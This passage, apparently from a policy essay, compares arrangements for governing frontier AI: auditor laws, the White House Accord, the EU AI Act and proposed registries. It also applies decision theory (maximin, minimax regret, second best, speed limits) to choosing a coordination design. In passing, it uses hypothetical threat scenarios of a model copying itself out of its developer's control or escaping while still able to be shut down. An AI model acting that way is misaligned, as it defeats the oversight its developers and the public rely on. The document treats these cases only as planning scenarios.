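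California has come closest to such a market. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, are meant to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029. Auditors can also seek a stricter state credential. They may not have interests that impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the audited work in the previous 12 months.

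However, the laws license auditors without requiring any developer to have an audit. Developers still have one reason to get audited, since an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm. Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies.

### Who decides, observes and enforces

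Governments and companies have agreed on or proposed several other ways of dividing the work. In all of them, companies still compete to build frontier models, so the table covers the other three functions and what happens after a breach.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who observes | Who enforces | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Each company, with joint work on standards | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires | The company's own board committee | The company should fix the fault; the Accord sets no penalty |
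| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | EU lawmakers | Developers test and report; the Commission can examine models | The Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
| California's SB 53 | The state, though each company writes its own safety framework | Companies report incidents; the law protects whistleblowers | The state's attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
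| Bill that Anthropic circulated, October 2026 | Congress | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | The federal government, through a court | A court can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Congress, with states free to go further in most areas | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Regulators, alongside the courts | Damages for harm caused by carelessness, even if the company complied with AI law |
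| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Governments, by agreement | Independent checkers | Still to be negotiated | Still to be negotiated |

**The White House Accord** fits on a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control:

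1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they didn't choose a common auditor or testing method. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The promises may have more legal force than that suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. But they are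 so general that a company can keep them with very modest controls.

At a meeting on 3 December, the administration and the companies added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim to" have its board committee meet by then. These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't help anyone judge whether the auditor is any good.

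**The EU AI Act** divides observation and enforcement by subject. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind that frontier developers build. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must evaluate the model, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. An industry code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail on these requirements.

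The Act also separates warning about risks from deciding how to respond. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission that a model looks dangerous, or that it should face the stricter rules even though it falls below the threshold. The Commission then decides what to do, and can demand documents, examine the model and restrict its sale. This suits frontier models better than leaving each national authority to judge for itself.

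The Act is weakest on models that developers keep to themselves, which are often their most capable. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the Act imposes some duties during development, but that tools a company never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime.

In practice, American state laws apply to frontier developers across the country, because a developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Other states have added their own duties, such as the safety audits Illinois requires, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each state's law is a separate check that continues to work if another state or the federal government loses interest, though companies complain that the laws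 form a patchwork.

President Trump has tried to remove some of these checks. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that he set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws he considers onerous. The task force has to persuade judges, since a president can't cancel a state law by order. Congress could override state laws by passing a federal law, which is called preemption. The White House (2026) has only proposed a national policy framework for AI. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and outside evaluation.

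Federal preemption of state AI laws matters less than what replaces them. A strict federal rule might improve on the state laws even if it barred states from adding to it, but a weak one would replace several checks with a single poor one.

Anthropic's position on this has been unclear. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill the company circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill because the wording wasn't precise enough. A month later, Amodei listed five elements of good legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better successors), and pacing of the frontier. He wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, and he opposes any weakening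 of existing liability.

The last two elements set this list apart from the Accord and the state laws because they affect the speed of development. thezvi doubts that the first three would constrain companies. A reluctant company could write a risk report that technically complies with the law but reveals little, and Anthropic itself already produces one safety framework for California and another for its own use.

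**The Manchester Compact** is the least developed of the six. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November and intends to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The G20 includes both the United States and China, which the EU and the American states can't bring together to negotiate. But its members act by consensus, so either country could weaken the text.

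### Shared standards that respond to speed

Bank regulation is a precedent for a more demanding division of labour. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets common standards, and each country's supervisor applies them. Mehta proposes the same structure for AI. National bodies would collect reports in a common format, pass warnings between laboratories and apply safety requirements that become stricter as the danger increases.

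The size of those requirements would depend partly on a score for each model:

score = *C* × *A* × *R*

where *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, and 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry. A model with a high score would need more testing, more audits and slower deployment.

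A second rule makes the proposal relevant to pacing. It is modelled on the requirement that banks hold extra capital when lending grows quickly. If scores across the leading laboratories rise fast, requirements tighten for all of them. This makes going faster more expensive without any official having to choose a speed limit.

The score is a poor guide to the danger of a race, though. A fully autonomous model that does research inside one company might have a reach of 0.05 and so score a twentieth as much as the same model on general sale, although it may be doing more to speed up development. Mehta partly corrects for this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models. The scheme would also start as a voluntary pilot, since neither of the American agencies Mehta suggests can compel developers to report incidents.

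### What the safety policies leave out

All of these arrangements concentrate on preventing accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) is about what happens when prevention fails. The paper is a conceptual argument, not a systematic audit, and compares the published safety policies of leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the way governments prepare for nuclear accidents, pandemics and failures of critical infrastructure.

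Mengesha credits the companies with setting clear internal triggers and naming the people who decide. But each policy covers one company and sorts dangers into separate categories. None explains what several companies and governments would do together if, for example, a model copied itself out of its developer's control but then failed to improve itself, or a cyberattack disabled a biological laboratory's safety systems.

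Mengesha says three things are missing: a common vocabulary for failures that cross categories, an agreed path for passing a warning upwards, and knowledge of what the other parties will do once their own triggers are met. Other fields have versions of all three. The IAEA has a standard scale for nuclear events, so that countries don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. In the United States, a designated agency brings together the operators of each kind of critical infrastructure.

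Mengesha blames the gap on incentives. Preparation benefits everyone, but only those who prepare pay for it. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published plan limits what they can do in a crisis.

The proposed remedy is a scenario response registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts and test them in exercises. It could reward good plans with easier access to public computing power, or require a bond that a company would forfeit if it didn't act as promised.

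### Partial coordination now, or complete coordination later

Mengesha thinks that a global agreement is unrealistic at present, and that it is better to start with imperfect coordination than to lose time waiting for one. Lasting international arrangements often begin with a few willing members and grow as trust does. Even a few members benefit, because each becomes less uncertain about what the others will do. Institutions also need practice, which they can't get until they exist. A small registry would need only scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans.

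Some historical evidence supports this. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) studied the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19, and found that governments respond best to a crisis when they can build on existing institutions and expertise. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older safeguards, including banking supervision and the football referee, and report that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Selection bias weakens both findings. A study of past crises cannot include one that nobody survived, and a list of safeguards that people still remember omits rules that began the same way but didn't last.

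The main objection is that voluntary layers do not limit the speed of AI development. This is true of the Accord, as Gan also concludes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

An earlier American measure shows that this was a deliberate choice. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government pre-release access to certain models. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the final version allows up to 30 days for this access, down from 90 in drafts. David Sacks praised the change because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases.

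Mengesha's registry wouldn't slow anyone down either. It would reduce the harm from accidents that society survives, such as the escape of a model that engineers can still shut down, but it would do little about an irreversible accident. Some evidence in the paper even suggests that a registry is a poor way to restrain a race. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which people stopped cooperating to avoid a disaster once they no longer knew where the danger began. By exchanging plans, developers would learn more about one another but nothing about where the danger begins. If their payoffs match the first table, where each prefers to race whatever the other does, knowing more about a rival's plans won't change their choice.

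Whether partial coordination is still worthwhile depends on how it affects the chances of a binding rule. Suppose that a voluntary scheme would lower the monthly hazard by 10 percent at once, and that a binding rule would lower it by 80 percent but take two years to arrive. If the scheme doesn't affect when the rule arrives, it simply reduces risk. But if it delays the rule by making politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem, it can add more risk than it removes. With a constant hazard, this happens once the delay exceeds about three and a half months. The tolerable delay is shorter if the hazard is rising.

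In the United States, voluntary AI safety practices have become law in California but not at the federal level. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, and President Trump obtained another set three years later, but Congress did not make such commitments law in between. In 2025, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several had already written voluntarily. Disclosure places little burden on developers, however, and no government has yet turned a voluntary practice into a legal limit on the speed of AI development.

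The Accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators would still have to add a speed limit, as Amodei proposes.

Voluntary layers can make such a limit easier to enforce. In Gan's model, a pact to pause lasts longer if the leader can restart quickly after a breach. A registry could contain plans for such a restart, including what evidence would count as a breach and who would decide. Auditors already working inside the companies could start checking a limit as soon as it took effect, while a new inspectorate would first have to hire and train staff.

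Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish voluntarily how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. They ask nobody to slow down, and a single laboratory could begin without its rivals' consent. If building times kept falling while checking times did not, outsiders would see that checking was falling behind. A legislature could then use the figures to set a limit, such as forbidding a company to start training its next model until outsiders had finished checking the last one. It would also have to define a finished check, because companies in a hurry would look for the fastest evaluators.

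## Why no single design can be shown to be best

A way of coordinating AI developers can be called the best in three senses. It may be best in a given model, as a common rule is in Gan's model of three racing developers. It may have the best worst case over a stated set of models, meaning that its worst result across those models is at least as good as any other design's. Or it may be best whatever the truth about AI and whatever people value. Economists have proved results about particular models and about worst cases, but nobody has shown that any design is best in the third sense.

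### Three designs in three states

Suppose a group of governments can choose to have no joint rule, to rely on mutual commitments among developers, or to create a single authority. The governments don't know whether the danger is low or high. If it is high, they also don't know whether the authority would be competent or captured by the developers. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| Design | Low danger | High danger, competent authority | High danger, captured authority |
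|---|---|---|---|
| No joint rule | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual commitments | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Single authority | 5 | 9 | 1 |

No design is best in all three columns, so the governments need a rule for choosing under uncertainty. If they are fairly sure that the danger is low, they might give the three states probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent and choose the design with the highest average payoff. If they don't trust any probabilities, they might use the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule and choose the design whose worst payoff is highest.

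They could also use minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the gap between the best payoff available in a state and the payoff of the chosen design in that state. For example, if the danger is high and the authority would have been competent, governments that chose no joint rule have a regret of 9 points. Under minimax regret, governments choose the design whose largest regret is smallest.

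| Rule | No joint rule | Mutual commitments | Single authority | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average (80, 10 and 10 percent) | 8.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 | No joint rule |
| Best worst payoff | 0 | 3 | 1 | Mutual commitments |
| Smallest maximum regret | 9 | 6 | 5 | Single authority |

The governments could agree on every number in the payoff table and still disagree about what to do. Adding more decision rules doesn't settle the disagreement. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts one that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which takes a weighted average of each design's best and worst payoffs. Optimists put more weight on the best payoff. An optimist would choose the design with no joint rule, and a pessimist would choose mutual commitments. Someone who weighted the best and worst payoffs equally would be indifferent, because all three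 designs would score 5.

### Can a principle pick the rule?

One way to choose between such rules is to list conditions that any sensible rule should meet. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared several rules this way, and Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006) extended the method.

A natural condition is that adding a new option should not change how the old ones rank against each other. Maximin meets this condition, but minimax regret does not. Suppose a fourth design lets any citizen ask a court to halt a training run. Its payoff is 0 if the danger is low, because lawsuits stop useful work, and also 0 if the authority is competent, because lawsuits restrict what it can do. If the authority is captured, the payoff is 9, because the courts do the authority's job.

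| Design | Regret, low danger | Regret, competent authority | Regret, captured authority | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint rule | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Mutual commitments | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Single authority | 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Citizen lawsuits | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret now favours mutual commitments instead of the authority, although it ranks the new design, lawsuits, last. Puppe and Schlag show that a new option can have this effect only if it is better than all the others in at least one state, as lawsuits are when the authority is captured. The change makes some sense, because the new design raises the best result governments could have achieved in that state. But a lobbyist could also change the decision this way, by proposing a design that nobody intends to adopt.

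Minimax regret meets a different condition, which maximin fails. The condition is that governments shouldn't rank the designs differently because there is some chance that an outside event will settle the outcome, with the same result whatever they choose. This applies even if the event's result varies between states of the world. Puppe and Schlag's results imply that no rule can meet all of the following: this condition, the one about new options, and the basic conditions that both rules satisfy.

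One of those basic conditions is that splitting a state into several with identical payoffs should not change how the designs rank. A simple average fails this test. With equal weights on the three states, the authority comes first with an average of 5. But suppose the governments divide low danger into three separate states, perhaps according to which industry AI transforms first, and weigh all five states equally. Having no joint rule then comes first with an average of 6, followed by mutual commitments with 5.4 and the authority with 5. Equal weighting therefore isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the states are divided.

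Maximin also has a problem when the stakes are extreme. Puppe and Schlag consider one option that yields 0 points in a bad state and 20 in a good one, and another that yields 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second, which gives up 10 points in the good state to gain 1 in the bad. If every possible outcome in the bad state is worse than every outcome in the good one, the conditions that normally single out maximin are equally consistent with a rule that ignores the bad state. Many people who fear human extinction think AI is like this, with even the best outcome in the dangerous world worse than the worst outcome in the safe one.

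### The speed limit with the best guarantee

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a definite answer for a regulator that does accept worst-case reasoning. In its model, a single firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and it can never scale back down. The firm learns by doing, since a larger scale reveals more, and by waiting, since some effects take time to appear. It knows at least as much as the regulator, which does not know what else the firm will learn or how fast. The firm also suffers less than society if the technology is harmful, or gains more if it is beneficial.

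The regulator can attach any charges it likes to any path the firm might take. The scheme with the best worst case turns out to be simple:

1. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only its own information.
2. It makes that path a cap. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays at or below the cap, and faces an unlimited penalty above it.
3. It moves the cap as it learns more.

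No scheme can guarantee a better result than the regulator choosing the path itself, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The cap guarantees a result at least that good. A firm that stays below the cap must have learned something that makes caution worthwhile, and since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society would want to be cautious too.

A simplified example shows the value of the guarantee. Suppose that a technology has two levels and is beneficial with probability 0.7. At level 1, society gains 1 if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if not. At level 2, it gains 2 or loses 5. Given the regulator's information, the expected value to society is 0.4 at level 1 and −0.1 at level 2, so the regulator sets the cap at level 1. A firm with the same information would prefer level 2 because it bears only half of any loss.

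| What the firm knows | Society's gain with the cap | Society's gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than the regulator | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Whether the technology is beneficial | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The speed limit has the better worst case, but it halves society's gain if the firm knows the truth. A regulator that chose between these two policies by minimax regret would leave the firm alone, because the largest regret is 0.7 with the limit and 0.5 without it. The speed limit is therefore best only for a regulator that cares most about the worst case.

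Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the limit works without the regulator committing to it in advance. Other schemes can have the same guarantee, but if the technology has a finite number of levels, only this one would never give the regulator a reason to change it midway. At any point, every other way of continuing either does worse for some firm or some way of learning, or does no better for any. This is useful for governments, which can't easily bind their successors. Both results still hold if safety research can make a harmful technology safe over time.

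The results assume a regulator that shares society's interests, can observe how far the firm has scaled up, and can impose a penalty that no firm would risk. The regulator must also know the benefit or harm of each level and start with a probability that the technology is beneficial, so its uncertainty is deep about what firms learn but not about the danger. The theorem gives the best limit for a regulator's own beliefs, but it doesn't establish which regulator's beliefs are right. In the example, a regulator that put the probability at 0.45 instead of 0.7 would stop the technology completely, because even level 1 would then have a negative expected value.

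The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out races. A firm that expects a rival to win may speed up even after learning something worrying, and the proof relies on firms not doing that. The theorem compares only schemes that a regulator imposes, so it cannot show that central limits are better than mutual commitments. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

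### When everybody learns the same thing

Which policy is best depends on what firms and regulators know. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back to the old one. Firms and the government have the same information and learn only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that none is coming.

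The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. An illustrative calculation assumes a 20 percent initial probability that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average of 20 years before it arrives. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption because the damage the technology can do grows with its abilities. It also makes future output more valuable relative to today's, so a short delay sacrifices less output in relative terms. This holds when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement justifies quicker adoption.

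Waiting provides very little information over the periods that matter for frontier AI. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, 20 years without a disaster lowers the probability of one from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Eighteen months without a disaster, which is how long a full-speed takeoff lasts in Gan's scenario, lowers it only to about 19 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo would charge nothing below the limit. A separate tax for each industry achieves the ideal outcome if the regulator knows how much damage to expect in that industry and firms know nothing more. If firms do know more, the tax can distort how they respond to that information. The tax also depends heavily on figures that regulators would have to guess. For example, if a disaster would cost society four times an industry's output but cost the firm only twice that output, the formula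 gives a starting tax of 71 percent of output when the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 percent when it improves by 3.8 percent.

A single tax for all industries needs less information, but it can't change the order in which they adopt the technology. It achieves the ideal only if the industries that can do society the most harm would also suffer the most themselves. This condition may fail if, for example, AI-generated disinformation damages democracy but makes money for social media companies. In that case, a regulator could do better by letting low-risk industries proceed and barring the others until a set date.

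Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that making firms liable for harm afterwards is in many cases better than restricting them beforehand. Economists studying much the same problem have thus variously recommended a cap, taxes or liability, and each recommendation depends on who learns what, and when. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the type of hazard similarly determines whether a common rule on speed is essential or nearly redundant.

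### Why removing one defect can make things worse

Governments that can't identify the best design may also fail to improve an existing one by fixing its defects one at a time. Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) explained why in *The General Theory of Second Best*. An ideal outcome usually requires several conditions to hold together. If one of them can't be met, meeting another may make matters better or worse.

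Suppose one company has a monopoly on an AI service. The price that buyers will pay starts at 10 and falls by 1 with each unit sold. Each unit costs the company 2 to provide and creates a danger to everybody else valued at 4. This market has two defects, the monopoly and the danger that the company doesn't count.

| Policy | Units sold | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both defects | 4 | 8 |
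| End the monopoly only | 8 | 0 |
| Charge for the danger only | 2 | 6 |
| Do both | 4 | 8 |

The monopolist sells less than would be best for its customers, but this happens to be the right amount once the danger is counted. Ending the monopoly without also charging for the danger destroys the whole benefit. If the company is charged for the danger but keeps its monopoly, it cuts sales that were already low enough. The two defects cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen here, but they would offset each other to some degree with many other numbers.

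In frontier AI, fixing one defect can worsen another. Antitrust enforcement keeps companies from exploiting their customers, but it may also stop them from agreeing to slow down. Inspections can reassure rivals that nobody is cheating, but they can also leak methods that help the follower catch up. The prize for arriving first drives the race, but it also funds much of the research. *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (Lipsey, 2017) argues more broadly that many supposed distortions are what makes an economy grow.

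*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) extends the theorem beyond economics to institutions and the principles behind them. Drawing on Wiens, Schwarz asks whether we should get as close as we can to an ideal we can't reach. In the payoff table, a design closer to the ideal does worse than one further from it. An ideal design would probably have a binding limit and an honest authority to enforce it. A captured authority with a binding limit has one of these features, but its payoff is 1, compared with 3 for mutual commitments, which have neither.

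Rodrik (2008) argued in *Second-Best Institutions* that suitable institutions for developing countries take account of local market and government failures that nobody can remove quickly. They therefore often look very different from the best practice that advisers had urged these countries to copy. The same caution applies to copying nuclear inspection or bank supervision for AI, since both depend on conditions that AI may not meet.

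Lipsey and Lancaster meant the second-best theorem to show only that policymakers shouldn't apply the rules of an ideal world one by one to a world that isn't ideal. Some economists have taken it as a reason to do nothing until someone has worked out the best policy for the whole economy, but Lipsey rejects this reading.

Economists disagree more about what to do when information is very poor. Yew-Kwang Ng argued for following the ideal rule. If nobody knows which way other defects shift the best policy, a departure from the rule is as likely to be wrong as right, and a wrong departure does more harm than a right one does good. Lipsey replied that this works only if the rule is already in force and everything else was ideal until recently. From any other starting point, the same reasoning supports keeping the current policy. Neither default is much use for pacing AI, because there is no agreed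 ideal rule to follow, and keeping the current policy means letting developers continue to accelerate.

### What trials can teach

A common response to these problems is to try several designs and learn from the results. This works best when failures are survivable and happen often enough to count. Governments could stage breaches to see which inspectorate finds them first, or hold drills to measure how quickly a developer can restart after a pause. Such tests do little harm, even if a country finds that its inspectors are slow.

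Trials provide much less evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a new way of regulating developers carries a risk of global catastrophe of either 1 percent or 10 percent a year in each country that uses it, and that an observer initially considers both equally likely. After one country has used it for five years without a catastrophe, the observer should be 62 percent confident that the risk is 1 percent. If five countries each use it for five years without a catastrophe, that confidence should rise to 92 percent. But if the risk is actually 10 percent, there is a 93 percent chance of a catastrophe during the five-country trial.

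A record without disasters can also mislead the people taking the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, work out the worst case for how a developer might learn when the regulator relies on a simple tax without a hard limit. The developer learns nothing at first. After that, each step without a disaster makes it just confident enough to take the next one, although society would want to stop if it held the same belief. Society's losses can be unlimited. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, and they propose a hard limit to protect against it.

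Trying different designs in different places doesn't spread the risk if a failure anywhere harms everyone. Suppose four countries can use either of two designs, one with a 1 percent annual risk of global catastrophe in each country and the other with a 10 percent risk. Nobody knows which is which. If all four pick the same design, the world has an 81 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the first year. If two countries use each design, the chance is 79 percent. An investor diversifies so that gains on some shares will offset losses on others, but a safe country can't offset a global catastrophe that starts elsewhere. Variety is more useful where one success is enough, as when several inspectors look for the same breach.

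A common rule is also hard to test on a small scale. If only one of Gan's three racing developers holds back, that achieves less than a third of what a common rule would, so a disappointing national trial would be weak evidence against an international rule.

Acemoglu and Lensman leave experiments out of their main model, in which society learns equally fast however many industries adopt the technology. They suggest that if early use reveals how to use the technology safely, adopting it in a few industries first could make sense, although early use might also increase the risk. Some harms may not show up in a small trial. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that appear only when a technology has reached a large scale and enough time has passed.

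### Which options to keep open

The other standard advice is to avoid choices that can't be undone. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. The timing is difficult because governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, in the paper's words, "the window for meaningful governance may have closed".

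The original payoff table can be used to work out when delay is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is low, a 40 percent chance that the authority is competent, and a 40 percent chance that it is captured. If the governments have to choose now, the authority is the best choice, with an average payoff of 5. If they could learn the true state first, their average payoff would be 6.8. But they have no joint rule while they wait, and if they wait too long they are stuck without one, with an average payoff of 2. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of being too late is below 37.5 percent.

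They could do better by starting with mutual commitments. If they then found it too late to change, they would be left with 3.8 instead of 2, so they could accept up to a 60 percent chance of being too late. That calculation assumes that the commitments don't make an authority harder to create later, but critics of voluntary schemes fear they would.

Advice to keep options open doesn't settle the disagreement either, because the options people want to keep can conflict. Technology is hard to reverse, so someone who mainly fears losing control of AI will want to preserve the option of stopping. That means slowing down now, which may take a strong authority. But institutions can be hard to reverse too. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have had their veto since 1945, and no amendment to the UN Charter can take effect unless all five ratify it. Someone who mainly fears a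 permanent concentration of power will therefore want to preserve the option of abolishing the authority.

Governments can reduce lock-in by making rules that change with the evidence. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends deciding in advance which capabilities or incidents will trigger stricter controls, and reviewing the arrangements every three or six months. He bases this partly on the OECD's view that current evidence cannot rule out any path for AI up to 2030, from a plateau to an acceleration. He acknowledges that nobody has tested his framework empirically.

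Reviews at fixed intervals might be too slow in a fast takeoff. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger comes in the final three months. If an 18-month takeoff had reviews at months 6, 12 and 18, those three months would fall entirely between the last two reviews. Automatic triggers could work faster, provided somebody is continuously measuring the right things.

### Designs that can be ruled out

Even under deep uncertainty, a design can be ruled out without any probabilities if another does better in every state, which is called dominance. Suppose a single authority that also shields developers from lawsuits scores 4, 8 and 0 in the three states, while the same authority without the shield scores 5, 9 and 1. The governments can reject the version with the shield whatever they believe about the danger or the authority. It is worse whether they compare designs by averages, maximin or minimax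 regret.

A design can be ruled out even when no single rival is better in every state. Suppose adding a weak coordinating office to the mutual commitments would have payoffs of 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5 in the three states. The office does better than plain commitments if the authority would be competent, and better than the authority in the other two states. But the average payoffs of plain commitments and the authority are 6, 6 and 2, which are higher in every state. So whatever probabilities the governments use, at least one of those two designs has a higher expected payoff than the office.

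Some real proposals come close to being dominated. Under all three of Gan's assumptions about how productive safety research is, a pause that gives all computing power to customers reduces the danger less than a pause with safety work. If reducing danger is the only aim, the customers-only pause can be ruled out. But by Gan's formula, it makes the services customers receive each month of the pause about 49 percent more valuable, because their share of computing power rises from 45 to 100 percent. Showing that one design dominates another therefore requires agreement on what to count, but not on probabilities.

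A finding that one design dominates another also depends on the list of states being complete. For example, the legal shield might help if courts were likely to block useful safety work, a possibility the table leaves out. Someone who wants to defend a dominated design has to name a plausible state in which it does better, and others can then examine that claim.

Even rough agreement on probabilities can rule out more designs. With the payoffs in the original table, anyone who thinks high danger is more likely than low danger should expect mutual commitments to do better than no joint rule, whatever they think of the authority. Anyone who gives the authority less than a one in four chance of being competent should expect the commitments to do better than the authority, however likely high danger is. If the chance of low danger is 20 percent, the authority becomes the better choice once its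 chance of being competent exceeds about 31 percent. People who disagree widely about the odds may still agree on these comparisons.
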